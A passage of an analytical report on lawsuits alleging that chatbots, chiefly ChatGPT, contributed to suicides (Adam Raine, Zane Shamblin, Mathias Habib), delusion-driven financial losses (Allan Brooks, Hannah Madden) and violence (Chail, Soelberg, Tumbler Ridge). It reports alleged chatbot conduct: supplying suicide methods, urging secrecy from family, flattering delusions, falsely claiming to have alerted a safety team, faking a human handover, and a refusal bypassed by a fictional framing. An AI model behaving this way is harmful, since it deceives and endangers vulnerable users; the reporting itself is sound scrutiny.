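| From January 2025 | Suicide methods | Gave detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources |
| 10 March 2025 | Whether he counted as suicidal | Told him these were suicidal thoughts and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to |
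| Later in March | Plans to die that night, then three attempts | Suggested that he reach out for help or see a doctor, but kept the conversation going |
| 4 April | A fourth attempt | Gave first-aid advice, backed down when he played the injury down, and suggested medical attention only after he asked whether he needed it |
| 10 to 11 April | His parents' feelings, and his plan | Offered to help him write to them, and discussed the plan |

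Adam died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

Above all, his parents claim that ChatGPT took the place of people who could have helped. On 27 March, hours after ChatGPT had urged him to get medical attention, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother. ChatGPT allegedly answered that it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested that the conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

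OpenAI answered in a court filing on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats showed it had not caused his death. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI argued that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, had reached out to people around him without getting a response, and had broken the terms of use.

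The parents' own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also describes him trying to get his mother to notice an injury. ChatGPT allegedly responded that she was the one person who should have been paying attention, and that he was not invisible to ChatGPT.

The parents do not deny that ChatGPT recommended help, but they describe the crisis resources as perfunctory and object that the conversation always continued afterwards. ChatGPT could have referred their son to help a hundred times over seven months and still advised him against telling his mother on one night in March. If both accounts are accurate, the dispute is about how much weight to give the referrals when other replies advised the opposite.

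Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. It matters less for judging the quality of the replies. Teenagers with such a history are the users for whom a provider most needs working safeguards, and by his parents' account ChatGPT had months of messages showing that he was one of them.

### Zane Shamblin and Mathias Habib

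Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in October 2023, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*. The law firm represents his parents jointly with the Tech Justice Law Project, which lists his case among seven the two organisations filed on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven users had died by suicide.

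Shamblin's lawyers allege that ChatGPT gradually drew him away from his family. Their summary, Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, blames features of GPT-4o that remembered earlier chats, mirrored his emotions and answered with affection and flattery. The most detailed evidence is from his last night, in July 2025, when he exchanged messages with ChatGPT for more than four hours. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot praised his preparations and repeatedly asked if he was ready. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human, although no human was there.

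CNN reviewed the log of that night and reported that ChatGPT first gave him a helpline number after about four and a half hours. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuits. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. This describes how the product should behave but doesn't address what happened that night.

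Mathias Habib, from Rabieh in Lebanon, was 15. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). According to the lawsuit, the turning point came when he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT then allegedly became a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas he had not asked about. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

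Mathias Habib's family alleges that in late March 2026 he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should act on them. They say that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. They also allege that on 22 April he asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death, and that ChatGPT helped. He died that month. The family says that ChatGPT knew he was a minor, according to *Mathias Habib's family sues OpenAI* (title translated from Arabic), a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

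According to Focal News, OpenAI's main argument in the coordinated California cases is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. That argument is about which law applies and does not respond to the family's account of the conversations.

Mathias's case differs most from Adam Raine's in his reported mental health history. When Tech Justice Law announced the suit in October 2026, it described Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and said that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, OpenAI could not rely on earlier risk factors as it does against the Raines. But the police finding is public only in the lawyers' summary, and "no history" may also mean no history that anyone knew of. Adam's parents learned what he had been writing only when they searched his devices, and a police officer who had interviewed them the day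 before might have recorded nothing unusual.

### Drift, repeated referrals and changed rules

Mathias's case would be the clearest example of drift if the evidence bears out the complaint. The conversation began with harmless subjects, he had no known suicidal thoughts, and the dark material allegedly came from the chatbot. The case would also show that drift can happen without enormous volumes of text, since his father speaks of a few conversations over three months. All of them took place after October 2025, when OpenAI announced an update that it said had sharply reduced bad responses in sensitive conversations. But there is less public evidence than in the other ChatGPT cases, and most of it comes from the family and its lawyers.

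Adam's chats moved from chemistry homework to his innermost thoughts, which fits the usual picture of drift, but some of the alleged failures happened much faster. On 21 March 2025 ChatGPT first resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered it after Adam said he was building a fictional character. OpenAI treats that explanation as a way of getting round the safeguards. His parents reply that ChatGPT itself had suggested the writing explanation shortly before he used it. Either way, the refusal lasted one turn, so a tester might have found this weakness in a short conversation.

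In Pierre's and Sewell's cases, the relationship deepened, but the chatbot may not have moved far from its normal behaviour. Eliza was a companion character from the start, and Pierre brought his fears to it. Sewell's chatbot was playing a fictional lover. A companion chatbot can fail a suicidal user without any decline in its safeguards, because its role never included much caution. A complaint about the original design therefore fits these apps better than a complaint about drift.

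Adam's chats are also the best example of safeguards that were triggered repeatedly without effect. Besides the referrals, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. None of the flags stopped a conversation. The software then rated his final photograph, which showed preparations for suicide, at 0% risk. The alleged handover to a human in Shamblin's case was worse than an ineffective referral because it could make a person believe that help was coming.

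The Raines also blame two changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. They say the rules required it to refuse requests for self-harm content until May 2024. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this requirement with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations. The parents say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language.

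The dates support only part of this argument. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, so all his conversations took place under the May rules. Those rules may explain why ChatGPT continued the conversations, but not why its replies changed between autumn and spring. The February change falls within that period, but by his parents' own account ChatGPT was already giving him detailed information about methods in January. His use may also have grown for other reasons. The New York Times reported that illness had led him to switch to online schooling, which left him free to stay up late using ChatGPT.

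A change in a rulebook also doesn't establish when, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The complaint isn't entirely consistent about the rules either, since elsewhere it says the later ones still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests while assuming that users meant well. OpenAI's internal training records could settle the question. Shamblin's full chat history might help too, because he began using ChatGPT seven months before GPT-4o appeared. If the replies became markedly more intimate soon after the switch to GPT-4o, that would be better evidence of a product change than anything in Adam's logs, which all come from the later period.

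The parents' argument about testing is stronger. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test with single prompts but 73.5% on one with multi-turn conversations. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length. Even so, OpenAI could learn little about how GPT-4o would respond to a user like Adam from a perfect score on single prompts.

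### What a complaint cannot show

The totals in a complaint can mislead as easily as the selected excerpts. Adam's parents report that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. ChatGPT writes longer messages than most teenagers, and a reply that recommends a suicide helpline several times may add several mentions, so the ratio doesn't establish that the chatbot kept returning to the subject. Nobody can tell from the count how many of the 1,275 mentions were warnings, neutral information or encouragement.

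Other figures in the complaint suggest that the balance of subjects may have changed less than the totals imply. Flagged messages rose roughly eightfold, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Adam's overall use rose about as steeply between January and April. If those figures are comparable, the share of his messages that were flagged stayed about the same, and the main change was how much he was talking to ChatGPT. The messages may still have become more serious, but showing that would require someone to read all of them in order without knowing which side the result would help.

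Any claim about drift depends on the order of events, which can be wrong even in a careful complaint. The Raines' complaint dates the exchange about the parents' feelings to five days before their son's death in one place and to 10 April, the day before he died, in another.

The similarity between complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of law firms files many of them. Shamblin's lawyers filed a memorandum covering eight cases, including his, to request the coordination that the San Francisco Superior Court later granted in *Order Re* (2026). They attribute psychological dependency to "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and four other features. The Raines' complaint, from a different firm, lists the same five features in the same order and in nearly the same words. The products may well have had these features, but eight complaints that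 describe a pattern in the same phrases are not eight independent observations of it.

Chat excerpts can prove that ChatGPT gave a particular reply, provided that the log is authentic and the context doesn't change the meaning. If it told a suicidal 16-year-old to keep his plans from his family, it failed, whatever happened to other users. But excerpts alone can't show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides, which requires a comparison group. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 80,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of those people would have left distressing chat logs.

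By December 2026 the coordinated California proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News, some of them brought by users who are still alive. That is too few cases to show whether deaths have increased. A 1% rise above the baseline number of deaths would mean 800 more a year, most of which would never reach a court. This estimate is rough because ChatGPT users differ from the world's population in age, wealth and country. A proper study would compare people with similar histories who used chatbots to different degrees, and would have to account for the likelihood that people use chatbots more when they are already getting worse.

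Lawsuits also leave out people helped by chatbots. The best-known evidence of such help is a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). They questioned 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty (3%) said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

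Thirty such reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't be counted as lives saved and weighed against the deaths. The students judged for themselves what would have happened without Replika, and the study had no comparison group. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, and all the participants were adults who had used the app for more than a month, so people who had found it useless or upsetting were less likely to take part.

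## Cases that ended in financial loss

Two legal organisations brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, three of which concern users who are still alive. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin each allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions and that they lost money, work or a home as a result. Their cases resemble conversation B. No court has tested their allegations.

### How praise leads to spending

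A delusional spiral tends to start with something the user already cares about, such as a business plan, a scientific puzzle or a spiritual question. The chatbot praises the idea, the user returns with a bigger version of it, and the chatbot, being sycophantic, is likely to praise that too. The belief can grow without either side adding any evidence for it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) compares this feedback loop to the psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion.

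Initial scepticism doesn't always protect people. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, a Californian who thought it was "absolutely insane" when ChatGPT claimed to have been with her through past lives. The chatbot insisted, told her she was 42,000 years old and described those lives in detail. After enough repetition, she began to feel that it might be true.

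A belief can lead to financial loss when it gives the user a reason to act. Someone who expects to license a valuable patent has a reason to leave a job, and someone who expects divine rescue has less reason to fear an overdraft. Such a person may still be able to handle practical tasks such as applying for a loan. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, found clear delusional beliefs in the cases his team analysed, but no hallucinations or disordered thinking of the kind seen in schizophrenia.

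It is less clear that a chatbot can start a spiral in anyone who brings it an invention. In simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, delusion-related language did not rise in the comparison group, which included users of Reddit's engineering and physics question forums, where inventors might post. This is mildly reassuring about conversation B, although their classifier could easily miss a hopeless business plan written in sober language.

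### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, 48, founded a recruiting business in Ontario and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he asked it in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms, and it gave an ordinary answer. When he remarked that current methods seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The conversation led to a theory of numbers that change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". It allegedly told him its simulations had worked and the theory could break the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks told a friend he could patent the discovery and become wealthy by licensing it.

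Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to the complaint, and each time it reassured him. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role-play. ChatGPT said no, and argued that his struggles with the code proved the work was real. Six days later he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT answered that his brother had not seen the whole process. It cited Brooks's requests for peer review as evidence that he was not deluded, and offered to help him write a humbler version of the story for his brother.

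ChatGPT also helped him draft warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies. When nobody replied, it allegedly told him that the silence showed how serious the discovery was and that a security agency was probably watching him. By then both criticism and silence counted as evidence for the theory, so nothing outside the chat could easily correct it.

According to the complaint, Brooks used ChatGPT for more than 300 hours in 21 days, or over 14 hours a day. The spiral ended when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which gave the chance that it was true as close to 0%. Gemini's answer may have been better because the earlier conversation was missing, or because Gemini was a better model. For *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times had Gemini and Claude models continue Brooks's conversation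 from various points, and both answered much as ChatGPT had. That suggests the history mattered a great deal, although this was a newspaper's test of a single conversation.

The complaint also relies on an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who ran OpenAI's classifiers over more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages from one conversation. They flagged 83% for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler noted that the rates vary between conversations. The percentages measure how often ChatGPT flattered Brooks in that conversation, but not whether the flattery increased as the conversation went on.

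When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it eventually wrote that it had reinforced a false narrative. His lawyers treat replies from this period as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him. The replies are weak evidence of that, because a chatbot that agrees with everything will also agree with an accusation. ChatGPT also told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's safety team, which it had no means of doing. More useful to him is an email in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI's support staff acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", though a support agent's reply to a distressed customer is not an investigation.

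Brooks claims devastating financial harm, but the complaint's account of those weeks gives no amount. He paid for a ChatGPT subscription, his work suffered, and by November 2025 he was on short-term disability leave, according to The Star's *Lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions* (2025). His lawyers also say he withdrew from his business. Most of the loss therefore seems to be income and reputation rather than savings.

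### Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin

Hannah Madden's case involves more direct advice about money. Madden, then an account manager at a technology company, began using ChatGPT for work in 2024. By June 2025 she was also asking it about spirituality in her own time, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT allegedly began writing as divine entities. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, reports that it called her a "starseed" and a "cosmic traveler".

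Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Madden's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. According to the summary, ChatGPT then pushed her to quit her job and encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and use up her credit cards, saying that divine forces would wipe out the debt. It allegedly wrote, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment," and advised her to reject help from police who came to her home. Madden later spent time in involuntary psychiatric care and came out deep in debt, though the summary doesn't give the amount. She sued on 6 November, so if the change did begin in June, all of this happened within about five months.

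If the quotations are accurate and complete, this is stronger evidence of drift than anything in Brooks's case. ChatGPT flattered Brooks almost from the start, and much of what it told him was the kind of false praise it gave many users that spring. It is hard to imagine ChatGPT telling Madden in 2024, in answer to a work question, to run up debts that God would cancel. Even a filter that read only that reply might have caught it. The full log would show whether ChatGPT gave the advice in earnest or as part of a role-play Madden had requested, and how often it urged caution.

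Jacob Irwin, 30, worked in cybersecurity and had used ChatGPT to write code since 2023. *Suicides and Delusions* (Burg, 2025) reports his claim that ChatGPT told him he had discovered a theory that would let people travel faster than light. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025, and Tech Justice Law says he lost his home because of the crisis. As described, the loss resulted from his illness rather than from a purchase that ChatGPT recommended.

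### Did the chatbot or the illness cause the spending?

Reckless spending and staying up all night on a grand project are both recognised symptoms of mania. A person at the start of a manic episode may therefore talk to a chatbot for fourteen hours a day and empty a bank account, and would perhaps have emptied the account without the chatbot. Brooks's brother raised the possibility of mania at the time. The plaintiffs respond in their complaints that they had no earlier history of mental illness, but the same would be true of anyone having a first episode.

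*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, by the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard (2026), describes a patient whom doctors could examine while he was ill. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development and very personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians, and his behaviour became so erratic that he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward.

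Doctors found no drug use or physical disorder, and neither the man nor his family had a history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. A medical report is better evidence than a complaint on whether someone was ill and what else might explain it. But it can't show that this man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since mania often first appears in early adulthood. Østergaard's summary mentions no financial loss, but someone who believes he can predict share prices could lose a lot of money.

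Madden's illness and the chatbot's advice could both have contributed to her losses. If she was already manic when she asked about her overdraft, a warning might have limited the damage, and encouragement could have made it worse.

### Pressure to pay, betting advice and wrong answers

People can also lose money through chatbots without becoming deluded. Some companion apps charge for romantic or more intimate features, which gives them an incentive to ask for payment when the user is most attached. In January 2025 advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika sent users blurred "romantic" images and asked users who tried to view them to upgrade. The alleged sales technique would be objectionable no matter how long someone had used the app.

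Researchers have better evidence on how chatbots pressure users to keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots often responded to a goodbye with appeals to guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The study measured messages and time, so it doesn't show whether the extra time leads people to spend more money.

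Brooks's complaint alleges that ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, encouraged him to buy a paid plan within a week of his first questions about the theory. It allegedly told him that if he was serious about continuing, the plan would let them work "almost like lab partners". He subscribed, and although the monthly fee was trivial compared with the other losses he claims, the pitch depended on the false belief that there was a discovery to work on.

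The evidence that betting or investment advice grows riskier over a conversation is much weaker. Jon Reed, a reporter at the technology site CNET, informally tested ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. He asked for football betting tips, then for advice about problem gambling, then for tips again, and both chatbots provided them. When he opened a new chat and raised problem gambling first, both declined to give tips. The order of the messages seems to have changed the outcome, as the research on context would predict. But a few chats by one reporter can't establish a failure rate, and although the chatbots kept giving tips, the tips did not become more reckless.

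A test for drift in financial advice would have to keep the user's finances fixed. Suppose a simulated user with 20,000 in savings asks at turn 1 how much to put into a single company's shares, then asks again at turn 100 after describing a run of lucky trades. If the recommended amount rose from 1,000 to 8,000 while the user's income, debts and savings stayed the same, that would be drift. The higher amount might be reasonable, though, if the user had inherited 200,000 in the meantime. As with any check for drift, the test would also need a version in which the user gives the whole trading history in the first message.

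Plainly wrong answers are the easiest of these failures to demonstrate. The British consumer group Which? reported in 2025 that when it asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not notice that the tax-free limit was £20,000. Poor tax advice is also among the harms alleged in complaints that eight US states filed in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Such errors can occur in a chatbot's first reply, so they need not involve drift.

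### Why these losses are hard to count and to litigate

Financial losses linked to chatbots are harder to count than deaths, which are certified and often investigated. Nobody keeps a register of people who quit their jobs because a chatbot praised their idea. Many of them may be too embarrassed to mention it, and some will still believe in the idea. Bank statements show the date and amount of each payment but not the reason for it. They also leave out lost wages, which depend on how long the person would otherwise have kept the job.

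Suppose the user in conversation B spent the 60,000 in twelve monthly payments of 5,000, and the chatbot first recommended spending after the fourth. The provider would argue that the chatbot's advice had nothing to do with the first 20,000. It would add that the user chose to make every payment, that new businesses often fail, and that any equipment still has some resale value. The user would respond that four months of praise led to the first payments as much as the recommendation led to the rest. Both could be partly right, and no single chatbot message would settle the dispute. In conversation A the parties would also argue about causation, but they would agree on what the harm was and when it happened.

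Proving such a case can cost more than the plaintiff lost. Lawyers for Brooks, Madden and the other plaintiffs told the San Francisco Superior Court that preparing eight cases for trial would require depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Coordinating the cases spreads that cost over many claims, some of them for deaths, but it would not make sense for someone who had lost 60,000 and sued alone to pay for all of it.

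That person might not reach a court in any case. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* page says that if a complaint is unresolved after 60 days, either party may start arbitration, unless the user has opted out. Arbitration is private and has no jury. It can be cheaper than a trial, but its results are usually confidential, so other users learn little from them.

Brooks and Madden have partly avoided having to prove a purely financial claim. The coordination papers describe both lawsuits as personal injury actions over harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder". Brooks's complaint and the summary by Madden's lawyers attribute the financial harm to the mental health crisis. Madden needed psychiatric care and can cite a mental health injury. The user in conversation B never saw a doctor and lost only money, so they would first have to persuade a court that believing the chatbot was an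 injury.

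## Cases involving extremist content and violence

Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden say their own conversations harmed them. In the cases below, the victims or intended victims took no part in the conversations.

A chatbot can contribute to violence in different ways, though news coverage often treats these cases as one problem. It can voice an extremist ideology, as in conversation C, confirm a user's delusion that someone is an enemy, or help plan an attack. A filter trained on the slogans of known movements might catch the ideology but would miss a reply agreeing that a relative is a spy. Questions that help someone plan an attack may look like ordinary requests for information.

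### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. Evidence about his state of mind is unusually good because the judge heard six days of psychiatric testimony before sentencing him.

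Chail had been talking to Sarai, a companion he created on the app Replika. But Hilliard (2023) found in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen earlier that year. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre and applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

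Three days after joining, he told Sarai he was an assassin. On 11 December the chatbot said it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later it said it would never let him die, but it agreed that they would be united in death.

The chatbot was still objecting to Chail's death on the last day, so these extracts don't show a steady decline. It reinforced a plan he already had and what the judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, called a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app, but it did not introduce his ideology. The judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and thought the psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest. Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and it was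 not a product of the illness.

The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis, but the prosecution's expert thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions, and one of the doctors who treated him thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The chatbot also played a part in his decision to stop. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered it telling him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this.

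Chail received nine years in custody and a further five years on licence, according to the legal blog obiterj (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he would return to Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, and serve the rest of his sentence in prison if he became well enough. The judge was assessing Chail's responsibility, so he did not rule on whether Replika's maker was also at fault.

### Delusions about an enemy

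Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025, then killed himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his ChatGPT conversations online, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbot repeatedly validated his fears. It told him his risk of delusion was near zero. When he said his mother had put drugs in his car's air vents, it responded as if this were true. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a restaurant receipt, it said the receipt contained symbols linked to his mother and a demon.

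In the reported exchanges, ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's private delusion, which had little to do with politics. The exchange about the receipt is the worst because ChatGPT supplied new "evidence" instead of just accepting his. Brooks's chatbot did much the same for his mathematics, but a false belief about a discovery mainly endangers the person who holds it. Soelberg's belief also endangered someone else, because it was about a person he lived with.

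The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a universe of conspiracies. If so, ChatGPT was too agreeable from the start, and it was Soelberg's belief that grew over the months. Soelberg had also been in difficulty for years, with police reports going back to late 2018 that describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

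A more recent lawsuit describes a clearer change in the chatbot's behaviour. James Gates, from North Carolina, survived an alleged poisoning in 2025 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 5 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and that it then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and avoid punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

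If this is accurate, the conversation drifted from confirming a belief to planning a killing. But "delusions" is the husband's description, and no court has decided whether his wife had reason to fear him. A chatbot that has only one spouse's account can't determine this either. It should take a report of abuse seriously and direct the user to help, which is a good reply even if the report is false. Helping to plan a murder is wrong whether or not the report is true, so that part of the claim, if proved, would be much easier to judge.

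### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University. CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* lists five wounded, while an Associated Press report carried by PBS lists six. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, pleaded not guilty.

A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports his claim that an initial review of the chat logs showed Ikner had asked ChatGPT for advice about weapons and timing. A bystander injured in the shooting alleges that the conversations in the days and hours before it also covered suicide, political violence and notoriety. These are mainly allegations that ChatGPT helped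 with planning, and discussing political violence with a user isn't the same as endorsing it.

According to CyberScoop, the complaint by Chabba's family says that ChatGPT could recall earlier chats and that hundreds of them, taken together, pointed to a plan that might be aimed at the university. The family also claims "upon information and belief" that Ikner was consulting ChatGPT in a campus car park on the day. That phrase means that they believe the claim but are not stating it from direct knowledge.

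The events the family describes could happen without any drift. ChatGPT's answers might have stayed equally factual and polite throughout while the questions added up to a plan. In that case, someone who copied one of the last questions into a new chat might well get the same answer. The safeguards would have failed because they did not evaluate the questions together, not because they weakened over time.

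### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The table combines accounts from a letter to a Canadian minister by OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O’Leary, 2026) and from the victims' complaints. On 8 December, *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reported on newly unredacted passages of those complaints.

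| When | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about mass violence and enjoyed the thoughts | Alleged |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system detected her account. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police | Admitted |
| After the ban | She used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed | Admitted |
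| About August 2025 | She asked how people online would see her after a mass shooting | Alleged |
| February 2026, after the attack | OpenAI found the second account once her name was public, and passed it to the police | Admitted |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI said that it would report the first account to police under its current criteria | Admitted |

OpenAI therefore knew in June 2025 that the account raised concerns about violence. The company confirmed that staff had considered telling the police and decided against it, the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026) reported. According to the magazine Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated the question, and company leaders concluded that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. British Columbia's government alleges in its own lawsuit that the leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police,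 according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. So far, OpenAI has publicly admitted that it considered a referral, but not that it overruled a recommendation to make one.

Johnson's report gives no dates for some of the most serious alleged exchanges. In one, Van Rootselaar said she had access to firearms. In another, she asked whether she should carry out a shooting at a particular shopping centre, and later wrote she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking this seriously but would not call the police.

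If these messages came from the first account, OpenAI had a named target and a stated intention in its records when it decided that there was no credible and imminent planning, and that decision would be hard to defend. If they came from the second account, the June reviewers could not have seen them, and OpenAI's failure was not noticing that a banned user had come back. The question about her reputation must date from the period of the second account, if the complaint dates it correctly. A ban can leave a provider knowing less about a dangerous user who returns, because the new account starts with no record of the old warnings.

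In the spring 2025 exchange, Van Rootselaar raised the subject of violence herself, and ChatGPT's replies changed in less than a day. When she first described violent thoughts, ChatGPT allegedly answered that having them without intending to act was more common than people realise. That would be a reasonable thing to tell someone frightened by unwanted thoughts, but she replied that she was not frightened, that she enjoyed them and that she sometimes thought about acting on them. By the next morning, ChatGPT was allegedly describing fantasies about terrorism as valid.

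ChatGPT also allegedly told her that she was no longer merely fantasising and that this was dangerous. As with the flags on Adam Raine's messages, identifying the danger did not make the system respond safely. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get round its safeguards and improve a weapon accessory, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If these reports are right, ChatGPT both reinforced her violent thoughts and gave her practical help. None of the reported exchanges shows it converting her to a political cause.

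Altman wrote to the community in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). When British Columbia sued later that month, its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the logs, apart from passages about weapons and explosives. Readers can now begin to check the order of the messages instead of relying on the excerpts each side chose.

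### Do chatbots draw people into extremism?

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described in The Telegraph in January 2024 how a Character.AI character presented as a leader of Islamic State had tried to recruit him. The character was designed to play an extremist, so its replies did not drift from a moderate starting point, and Hall was testing it rather than looking for a cause to join.

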